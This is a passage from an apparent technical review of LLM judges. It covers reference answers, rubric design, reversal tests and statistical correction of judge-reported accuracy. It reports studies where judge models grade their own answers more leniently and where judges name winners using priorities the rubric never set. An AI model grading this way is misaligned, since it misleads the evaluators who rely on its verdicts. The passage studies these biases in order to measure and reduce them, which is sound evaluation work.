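The comparison is fairer on the wrong answers, where the judge caught 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the source. So only about a quarter of the reference's lead in balanced accuracy comes from catching more errors. On questions like these, a good source may be nearly as useful as a reference.

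Seeing the question may have hurt the performance of the judge that had neither text. It flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only weak evidence that the judge's verdicts depend on its own beliefs.

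### Telling the judge how to use a reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reached a more favourable conclusion about open-ended tasks. Eleven open-weight judges compared 1,385 pairs of outputs from five datasets, which covered general instructions, conversation and summaries written to specific requirements. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose the output that people had preferred.

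They compared their own prompts with prompts from two earlier benchmarks, LLMBar and HREF:

| Prompt | Reference | Agreement, all datasets | Agreement, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | no | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| LLMBar | yes | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| HREF | no | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| HREF | yes | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| The researchers' own | no | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| RefMatch | yes | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| RefEval | yes | 79.1% | 74.5% |

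The LLMBar prompt gives the judge the reference but hardly any instructions for using it. The HREF prompt suggests comparing the outputs with the reference, mostly to help check facts and style. RefMatch tells the judge to identify which features of the reference matter for the task, then choose the output that is closer to it. RefEval presents the reference as an example of success. It asks the judge to check facts against the reference, see how the reference meets the instruction, and then compare how closely each output does the same. It also tells the judge to disfavor content that goes beyond the reference.

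With RefEval, agreement was 5.4 points higher than with the researchers' own prompt without a reference. Adding a reference to the earlier prompts raised agreement by only about two points. Weaker judges usually benefited more. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o, which had to use references it had written itself, fell from 81.0% to 80.7% on the summaries.

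### Do the two results conflict?

Two results on summaries seem to conflict. Giving the judge a reference alongside the article made it much worse at grading news summaries, but giving it a reference with the RefEval prompt improved agreement on summaries by 3.5 points.

The prompt explains only part of this. With the earlier prompts, a reference raised agreement on the summaries by half a point or less, so the gain seems to come from careful instructions. But the reference did no harm there even without those instructions, so a vague prompt alone doesn't explain the harm on the news summaries.

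Another difference is that RefEval's judges compared two outputs, though this explains less than it seems to. A judge that becomes suspicious of everything the reference omits may mark down both summaries and still prefer the better one. But balanced accuracy equals the chance of picking the sound sentence over a faulty one if the judge has only its flags to go on and guesses when they tie, so the judge of news summaries would still have fallen from 0.769 to 0.618 when comparing pairs. When the eleven judges scored each summary separately, they also agreed with people more often with a RefEval prompt (67.4% of the time) than with a different prompt that had no reference (60.8%).

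The most likely explanation is that the judges had different tasks. The judge of news summaries had to find factual errors, and a fact's absence from one reference is almost no evidence that the article doesn't support it. The other judges had to decide which summary better followed an instruction about something like length or focus. Such instructions narrow the range of good summaries, so an output that contains something the reference lacks may well have strayed from the instruction.

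This would also mean that RefEval isn't a safe fix for the news summaries, because its advice to discourage content beyond the reference would encourage the mistake that the judge there seems to have made. Nobody has tried RefEval on that task, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. A reference should help when departing from it is evidence of a fault, but these results don't support a general rule that references help with open-ended work.

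An evaluator can check whether a reference helps by using about 100 outputs that people have already graded. The judge grades them once with the reference and once without it, with the source provided both times if there is one. If the reference raises the false rejection rate much more than it lowers the false acceptance rate, the evaluator should leave the reference out.

### What to give the judge instead

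For short factual answers, the easiest improvement is a longer list of accepted variants. The evaluator can find most of them by collecting the candidates' answers that didn't match, grouping the identical ones and having a person rule on each group once. It also helps to decide in advance how precise an answer must be. FactForm, for example, accepts a full date where the key gives only the year, but gives partial credit for an answer broader than the key if the note doesn't cover the case.

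Using several references can help slightly with open-ended tasks. In the RefEval experiments, judges compared each pair once per reference and took a majority vote. Agreement rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references in one prompt did worse than RefMatch with a single reference on the same datasets, with agreement of 76.2% or 74.8%, depending on the wording, compared with 77.0%. Where no set of references can cover the good answers, a rubric may suit the task better.

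A judge meant to catch factual errors should have the source if one exists, and should also get a reference only if the test above shows a benefit. The judge may not need the whole source. In another experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, giving the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, with slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer. Giving the judge the source for a different item was worse than giving it none, and raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. Anyone who retrieves sources automatically should therefore check a sample of what the search returns.

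Finally, the judge can have a third verdict, "not settled by the reference", for answers that neither match the key nor clearly contradict it. The judge then doesn't have to guess, but this verdict shouldn't be the final grade. In four earlier graders that Feng and colleagues tested, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. The verdict was also among the least likely to recur when they reran the same grader.

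Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and the judge leaves ten unsettled, eight of them correct. If it grades the rest perfectly, counting the unsettled answers as wrong gives a score of 62%. Leaving them out gives 69%, which is close to the true 70% only because the unsettled answers happen to be correct about as often as the others. A model that often gives correct but unlisted answers would still get too low a score. It is better to check the ten against a source or send them to a person, then add the answers that pass to the key so that the judge can match them next time.

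## Using a rubric instead of an answer

A patient's question about blood pressure can have hundreds of good replies, and no list of reference answers will cover them all. An evaluator can still list what a good reply must contain and what it must avoid. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion in this rubric, and a rule turns the verdicts into a score.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, works this way. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points, and the judge decides only whether the answer meets it. If criterion j is worth w_j points, and z_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score for one conversation is

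score = Σ w_j z_j / Σ max(w_j, 0)

The denominator is the most points an answer could earn. Criteria with negative points describe faults, so a bad enough answer scores below zero. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. Each request usually gives the judge one criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries this way, with a median of 12 criteria each.

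The judge's own opinions can affect the score when it decides whether each criterion is met, and also when it combines those verdicts into a total if nobody has fixed a rule for doing so.

### Criteria that carry their own answer

Suppose the starting dose of an invented blood-pressure tablet is 5 mg a day, but the judge believes it is 10 mg. A candidate replies: "Start with 10 mg once a day. Your ankles may swell. Call an ambulance if you get chest pain." Here are two rubrics for grading this reply.

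| Points | Criterion that leaves the fact to the judge | Verdict | Criterion that carries the fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Gives the correct starting dose | met | States that the starting dose is 5 mg a day | not met |
| 2 | Mentions the main side effect | met | Mentions swollen ankles | met |
| 2 | Gives suitable emergency advice | met | Says to call an ambulance for chest pain | met |
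| −4 | Recommends an unsafe dose | not met | Recommends starting on more than 5 mg a day | met |

The reply scores 10/10 with the first rubric because the judge has to supply the dose itself and makes the same mistake as the candidate. It scores 0/10 with the second because the judge only has to compare the reply's 10 mg with the rubric's 5 mg, as it would with an answer key. The second rubric's wording may also help. "States that the dose is 5 mg" is about what the reply contains, so a judge that believes 5 mg is wrong has less reason to object than if it had to call a reply of 5 mg correct.

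Rubric criteria vary in how much they rely on the judge's own knowledge. One judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) requires that an item be "factually correct according to your knowledge", which amounts to grading without a reference. The criteria in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead specify the plant species or the engine size that the answer should give. Its judge can also return "missing" or "contradicts", so an omission doesn't count as a false statement.

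A criterion can look specific and still leave out the facts a judge needs to apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reply must name a standard second-line class of drug and a correct initial dose "that aligns with guidelines". The criterion doesn't state the class, the dose or what the guidelines recommend, so the judge has to know them already.

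Other criteria depend on taste, so there is no fact to put in them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges agreed with experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed its requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether its execution was clear.

#### How much the fact matters

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the grading guidance for 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Lin measured reliability as the share of score variation that came from differences between answers rather than between judges.

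| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the judges began to mark down official answers included among those they were grading. Once the judge had the official answer, the detailed criteria made no measurable difference.

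Lin had no human graders, so these figures measure agreement among the judges, not accuracy. Exam questions with an official answer are also the easiest case for a key. But the result suggests that a rubric helps mainly by supplying facts, and that splitting "is this right?" into ten smaller questions of the same kind would help much less.

### Reversing the criterion

If a judge really applies a criterion, reversing the criterion should reverse the verdict. Bagaria and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, using 1,000 conversations with replies from two models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The judge graded each reply against a criterion and then against a reversed version of it, with the conversation and the reply unchanged. This is the closest rubric counterpart to Lee and colleagues' test with swapped reference answers.

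| Outcome | Replies by Gemma | Replies by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge's verdicts depended little on what the criterion meant. The percentages are startling, but there are good reasons not to apply them to rubric grading in general.

These results come from a single judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. It graded all the replies, which Gemma and Llama wrote.

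When the verdict on a Gemma reply stayed the same after the criterion was reversed, it was "not met" both times in 99% of cases. The judge may have given "not met" to almost everything, but both verdicts can also be right. For example, a reply that never mentions doctors meets neither "advises seeing a doctor this week" nor its reversal, "advises against seeing a doctor this week". Another small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning was reversed. That check doesn't establish that every reply had to meet one of the two criteria, so having the verdict change in 100% of cases may not have been the right target.

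A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one reply that met it and one that violated it. Of 493 pairs, Qwen judged both replies correctly in 37.7%, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each reply would give 25%, 25% and 50%. If Mistral's replies met or violated the criterion as intended, about 60% of Qwen's individual verdicts were right.

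So this judge could barely apply the criteria. But the same model did quite well with a human-written answer key in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, where its kappa in single grading was 0.63. The tasks were different, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that comparing an answer with a key is easier than applying a physician's criterion.

#### Stronger judges

Newer judges apply criteria much more accurately. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared 18 judges' verdicts with human labels on 2,458 criteria for research reports and transcripts of coding agents in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

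| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size and age to the judge in the reversal test, performed close to chance. The reversal test probably shows more about small models from 2024 than about the judges people use now.

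Medical criteria seem harder, though. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three cheap current judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on HealthBench criteria. The judges matched the physicians' majority verdict only 70% to 80% of the time. Some of the shortfall may be disagreement among the physicians. On the legal and financial criteria in *PRBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.59 respectively.

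A reversal test on a stronger judge also needs a baseline, because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed the numbers on a rating scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and converted the new scores back before comparing. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both scales 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. When the original prompt was repeated, however, Gemma reproduced its own ratings 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and four for GPT-5.4.

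### When the criteria don't settle the winner

Even correct verdicts on every criterion may not determine which of two answers is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a visitor who asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one way and stays within 12 words. The rubric has one criterion for each of these four qualities, so each answer meets two. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the criteria it meets weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, but B wins by the same margin if the weights are swapped.

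To state this generally, let x_k be 1 if only A meets criterion k, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are equal. Let W be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if

Σ w_k x_k > 0 for every weighting w in W

and a verdict for B only if the sum is always negative. Otherwise a judge that names a winner has added a priority of its own. This isn't a factual belief like the wrong dose, but it has the same effect, because the verdict then depends on something in the judge that the evaluator didn't supply.

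Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test this. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. A program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, length and a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The two answers are equal in 289 pairs, and the criteria conflict in the other 1,345.

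The prompt gave the judge an explicit rule. An answer wins if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If the answers are the same on every criterion, the verdict is "equal". If each is ahead on at least one criterion, the verdict is "underdetermined". The prompt also told the judge not to infer weights or priorities, and not to count which answer wins on more criteria.

To rule out misreading, the researchers first showed the judges the results on each criterion without the answers. Six models with reasoning switched off, or without a reasoning mode, judged every clear win and every equal pair correctly. But they still named a winner in some conflicts, from 8.9% of them for Mistral Small 24B to 81.1% for GLM-4 9B.

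Many of these choices depended on which answer came first. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, it always chose the answer that met more criteria. Counting criteria gives including a required word as much weight as being correct, so a short, wrong answer that includes the word would beat a long, correct answer that omits it.

Reasoning almost eliminated the violations. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. GPT-6.1 Sol broke it in none of 400 cases when given the actual answers. But when the researchers left out the rule, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 cases, including 119 where it didn't state which priority it had used.

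#### A clear rule can still give the wrong winner

The explicit rule worked less well on open-ended answers. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs on which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, although the rule required it to defer. It had applied the rule correctly each time, but to its own verdicts on the three criteria, which didn't conflict. Even with the explicit rule, the result still depended on the judge's opinion of each criterion, and "truthfulness" leaves as much to the judge as "is medically accurate" does.

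A points system like HealthBench's settles the trade-offs because the people who wrote the rubric chose the weights, though they may not have chosen well. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of weights on human ratings of conversations, where people scored four criteria and also chose an overall winner. When they named a winner only if no criterion conflicted, they decided 78.0% of comparisons. When they allowed each criterion any weight from 0.20 to 0.40 and named a winner if all those weightings agreed, they decided 80.5%. The winner differed from the person's overall choice in 3.9% of the newly decided comparisons, compared with 0.9% of those already decided. A rubric's stated weights will also produce some wrong winners, but anyone can see the weights and dispute them.

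### Do objective criteria stop a judge favouring itself?

Judges tend to favour their own answers, and a good answer key reduces this without removing it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether a list of yes-or-no criteria leaves less room for favouritism than an overall score. They had 12 models each grade answers from all 12.

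They used two benchmarks on which a program can determine the right verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". From LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they turned 5,685 tests into criteria, so the judge had to say whether the code would pass each test. They then measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it:

self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate on the judge's own answers / average false acceptance rate on unrelated models' answers

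A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family. This table gives the ratio for six of the judges, with HealthBench added.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
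| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that objective criteria don't remove self-preference. The evidence is strong on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was clearly above 1 for 8 of the 12 judges. On IFEval it was above 1 for 11 of them, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.47, with an uncertainty range of 0.48 to 2.53.

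GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate overall, so it rarely passed other models' failing code, and its ratio of 20 is relative to that low rate. A judge that accepts 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have the same ratio.

The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from what the judge has to work out. It can check whether a text contains commas by reading it, but to judge whether a program passes a test, it has to trace the code and predict the output. If it misunderstood the problem when it wrote the code, it may well misunderstand it again when it checks. A verdict on an objective criterion can therefore still depend heavily on the judge's beliefs, whereas the result of running the test would not depend on them at all.

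Another explanation is that a strong model's few mistakes are hard for any judge to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. Among the hardest answers to grade, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, but gpt-oss-120b's fell to 1.13, so difficulty may explain much of that judge's ratio. Unlike Roytburg and colleagues, they didn't substitute other models' failures on the same problems, so their results can't establish how much depends on the judge having written the answer.

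HealthBench had no program to supply the right verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges. Compared with that vote, and after adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick graded itself more harshly than it graded others. Self-preference was stronger on criteria with negative points and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. On IFEval, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

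Lin found no sign that judges favoured models from their own family on the Taiwanese exams. That study is much smaller, with 24 questions and two model families, but most of its rubrics included the official answer. A judge given the answer may rely less on the belief it shares with the candidate.

### Writing criteria that leave less to belief

The most useful change is to put the fact in the criterion. A good test, from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), is whether a grader can apply each criterion without outside context or specialist knowledge. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criterion can fail this test. If a rubric asks only for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply, a judge may reward a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy for electronics is 30 days.

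| Weak criterion | What the judge has to supply | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Is helpful and factual | The shop's returns policy | States that customers must return electronics within 30 days |
| Uses the most up-to-date figures | Which figures are the latest | Uses the figures in the attached March report |
| The code is correct | The output of the code | None: run the tests |
| Is easy to follow | Its own taste | Explains each technical term where it first appears |

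The last rewrite has a drawback, because an answer can explain every term and still be hard to follow. A rubric made only of visible features may therefore be reliable but measure the wrong thing. It is better to keep a few criteria that depend on taste, report them separately and have people grade a sample. A criterion that states a fact also has the weaknesses of an answer key. If the dose is wrong, or correct for adults but not for children, the judge will apply the mistake to every candidate answer.

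Experts should supply the facts. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges did worse with rubrics they wrote themselves than with human-written ones, and extra computing time didn't close the gap. Letting a model edit a rubric is risky too. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tried three models as editors, and each moved the rubric towards its own standard. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when criteria were clarified without reference to human grades, judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. Evaluators would miss this if they checked a revised rubric only for agreement between judges.

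A program, rather than the judge, should combine the results for each criterion. HealthBench doesn't show its judge how many points a criterion is worth, so the judge can't trade one criterion against another. The people writing the rubric can assign points, rank the criteria by priority or make some compulsory, for example by failing any reply with a wrong dose. If they can't agree on a trade-off, the program should return "undetermined" when the criteria conflict, and the evaluator should report how often that happens.

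Single criteria need a similar option. Rao and Callison-Burch let their judges answer "cannot assess" as well as "met" or "unmet". This suits criteria that don't apply to an answer or that need evidence the judge doesn't have. Peng and colleagues found that judges otherwise tend to accept partial evidence or add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. They also found that checking four or five criteria in one request often lowered accuracy by more than ten points on long coding transcripts, but made little difference on research reports.

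#### A better reversal test

An evaluator can test the finished rubric on about 100 criteria and answers that people have already graded:

1. Write the exact negation of each criterion, such as "does not advise seeing a doctor this week". Every answer then meets one of the two, including an answer that never mentions doctors.
2. Where a criterion contains a fact, write another version with the fact changed, such as 10 mg for 5 mg, and include answers that give the changed fact.
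3. Have the judge grade the original criteria twice and each altered version once.
4. For the negations, count the pairs marked "met" both times separately from those marked "not met" both times. A judge that says "not met" to everything will produce only the second kind.

The repeated grading gives the baseline for noise. If the judge repeats its own verdict 96% of the time and correctly reverses it 90% of the time, about six of the ten percentage points of failure come from the reversal and the other four are noise.

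The two alterations reveal different faults. If a judge fails on the negations, it isn't applying the criteria properly, and the evaluator needs a stronger judge or simpler wording. If it handles the negations but marks "states that the starting dose is 10 mg" as not met when the answer gives that dose, it is grading the dose against its own belief.

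## Estimating the remaining error and correcting the score

Even with a correct key, a judge misgrades some answers, which changes the candidate's score. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* measured the size of this effect. Its 755 questions are about perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells, and the researchers computed every answer from a database of 45,441 devices. They found that six of the answers relied on suspect records, but leaving those questions out hardly changed the results.

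Six systems answered each question, which gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. All six ran on the same model, Qwen3-14B, and differed in what they could look up. One worked from memory, four searched the text of scientific papers, and one could also query the database. Three judges then graded the answers, with and without the key:

| Judge | With key: wrong accepted | With key: correct rejected | With key: reported accuracy | No key: wrong accepted | No key: correct rejected | No key: reported accuracy |
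|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

With the key, Qwen3-14B rejected about 153 of 924 correct answers (17%) and accepted about 371 of 3,606 wrong ones (10%). Although its error rate was higher on correct answers, there were so many more wrong answers that it marked about 218 too many answers as correct overall, which raised the score by 4.8 points.

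### From error rates to a reported score

Let p be the candidate's true accuracy, FRR the judge's false rejection rate and FAR its false acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − FRR of the correct answers and a share FAR of the wrong ones, so

reported = p(1 − FRR) + (1 − p)FAR

For Qwen3-14B with the key, this gives 0.204 × 0.834 + 0.796 × 0.103 = 0.252, as in the table. For Qwen3-8B it gives 0.204 × 0.927 + 0.796 × 0.170 = 0.324, which differs from the reported 32.5% only by rounding.

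The same judge can overrate weak candidates and underrate strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the reported score is too high when the true accuracy p is below FAR/(FAR + FRR) and too low when p is above it. For Qwen3-14B with the key, this threshold is about 38%. If its error rates stayed the same, it would give a candidate with a true accuracy of 60% a score of 54%.

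A reported score close to the truth is therefore weak evidence that the judge grades well. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given the papers and database queries that the systems had retrieved, but no answer key, it reported a score of 20.8%, which was almost exactly right. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and these errors happened to cancel out.

### Working back to the true accuracy

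Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (reported − FAR) / (1 − FRR − FAR)

For Qwen3-14B with the key, this is 0.149/0.731, or 20.4%, and for Qwen3-8B it is 0.155/0.757, or 20.5%. Epidemiologists have used the same formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

These two corrections work so well because the error rates come from the same answers that are being scored. Normally an evaluator has to estimate the rates from a sample that people have graded, and errors in those estimates change the corrected score more when the correction's denominator is small. The denominator is the judge's chance of accepting a correct answer minus its chance of accepting a wrong one, so the correction is least reliable for the judges that most need it. A one-point error in the estimated FAR moves Qwen3-14B's corrected score by about one point with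 the key, where the denominator is 0.731, and by about six points without the key, where it is 0.132.

Correcting the judge isn't always worthwhile, because an evaluator with a few hundred human grades could ignore the judge and report the share of those answers that people marked correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived a condition for when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than those grades alone. On the perovskite figures, Claude Opus 5.5 with the key easily meets this condition, but Qwen3-14B with the key narrowly misses it, even though it could grade any number of extra answers for almost nothing. When Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, where no key exists, none met the condition.

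### When error rates differ between candidates

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, so that rates measured on one candidate hold for the next. Shared beliefs break this assumption, because some candidates repeat more of the judge's mistakes than others, as Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests. Let m be the share of a candidate's wrong answers that repeat the judge's own mistake. If the judge accepts a share a of those and a share f of other wrong answers, then

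FAR = m·a + (1 − m)·f

Even if a and f are the same for every candidate, m is not. Take an invented judge with a = 40%, f = 5% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | Model related to the judge | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers that repeat the judge's mistake | 60% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | 26% | 12% |
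| Reported score | 64.4% | 58.8% |
| Score corrected with the pooled rate of 19% | 63.9% | 56.1% |
| Score corrected with the model's own rate | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The pooled correction gets the average of the two models right, but it widens the false gap between them from 5.6 points to nearly eight. The gap widens because the correction subtracts the same number from both scores, then divides both by the same number less than one. For the same reason, a pooled correction can never change a ranking. The unrelated model would need a true accuracy above 67% to rank above a related model whose true accuracy is 60%.

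#### How large the differences get

In the perovskite study, Claude Opus 5.5 without the key accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database, but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched papers. It reported the database system's accuracy as 66.4% instead of 52.6%. Correcting that score with Claude's pooled error rates would raise it to 95%. A figure computed from a database is hard to check by reading it, so a shared belief was probably not the cause of these errors. With the key, Claude accepted 0.8% of that system's wrong answers, which left almost nothing to correct.

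Shared beliefs are a likelier explanation for the wrong verdicts on the system that answered from memory. Its answers came from Qwen3-14B, so they should be close to what the same model believes as a judge. Without the key, Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of this system's wrong answers and ranked it first of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. But Qwen3-8B accepted even more of the wrong answers, 91.3%, so leniency towards confident guesses must be part of the explanation.

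False rejection rates can also differ between the models being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions. The judges had no key and saw each model's reasoning with the final letter removed. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. Mistral Large, one of the judges, rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and 1% of Qwen's, which put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

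Using each model's own error rates removed the bias but made the estimate too imprecise to be useful. The interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points because the denominator for Gemma was only 0.09.

Rankings are more reliable when the judge has a key and the candidates differ widely in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges grade nine models on 400 trivia questions using reference answers. Even the best judges' scores differed from the human scores by up to five points, and the gap varied by candidate. Yet Mistral 7B, a mediocre judge of individual answers, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did.

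### When only bounds on the error rates are known

An evaluator may know that a judge rarely accepts wrong answers without knowing the exact rate for each candidate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what can still be concluded from upper limits on the two error rates. Call the limits FAR_max and FRR_max. The judge accepts at least a share 1 − FRR_max of the correct answers, so the reported score is at least p(1 − FRR_max). At most, it accepts all the correct answers and a share FAR_max of the wrong ones, so the reported score is no higher than p + (1 − p)FAR_max. Rearranging the two gives a range for the true accuracy:

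(reported − FAR_max) / (1 − FAR_max) ≤ p ≤ reported / (1 − FRR_max)

The table applies this to three rows of perovskite results, with invented limits a little above the measured rates.

| Judge | Reported | FAR at most | FRR at most | Range for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with key | 20.1% | 1% | 5% | 19.3% to 21.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, with key | 25.2% | 15% | 20% | 12.0% to 31.5% |
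| Qwen3-14B, no key | 48.4% | 50% | 45% | 0% to 88.0% |

The range is valid even if error rates differ between candidates, as long as every candidate's rates stay under the limits. For the two invented models with equal accuracy, limits of 30% and 12% give ranges of 49% to 73% and 41% to 67%. The ranges overlap heavily, so the evaluator would not declare a false winner.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer recommend estimating the method's limits from human-labelled answers that are separate from the ones being scored, and using a cautious confidence limit instead of the best estimate. For example, a judge that accepted 3 of 100 wrong answers could have a true false-acceptance rate of about 8%. They also prove that without such limits, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is compatible with the verdicts, however many models vote.

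Some evaluators will want one number instead of a range. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) get one by estimating the score and the judge's error rates together while keeping the rates within plausible limits. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The method needs a small set of human-graded answers from the candidate to calculate the limits.

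### An audit plan

The most dependable correction comes from having people grade a random sample of each candidate's answers. Count a verdict of correct as 1 and a verdict of wrong as 0. Then

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's verdict) on the sample

A random audit doesn't assume that error rates carry over from one candidate to another, and its estimate doesn't involve dividing by a small number, which would magnify errors. On Fiedler's biology questions, a refined version was the only method tested that put the right model ahead, although it overstated the lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared a similar estimator with the pooled correction in simulations of four AI agents. The pooled correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never got the full ranking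 right in 250 runs. The estimator based on a random audit kept the average error for each agent below 0.3 points.

A reasonable audit uses about 200 human grades per candidate:

1. Ask the judge every question alone, and divide the questions by whether its answer agrees with the reference.
2. Draw 100 questions at random from each group, and use the same 200 for every candidate.
3. Have people grade the candidates' answers to these questions without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names. They should also check the reference, since a faulty key would otherwise mislead them and the judge alike.
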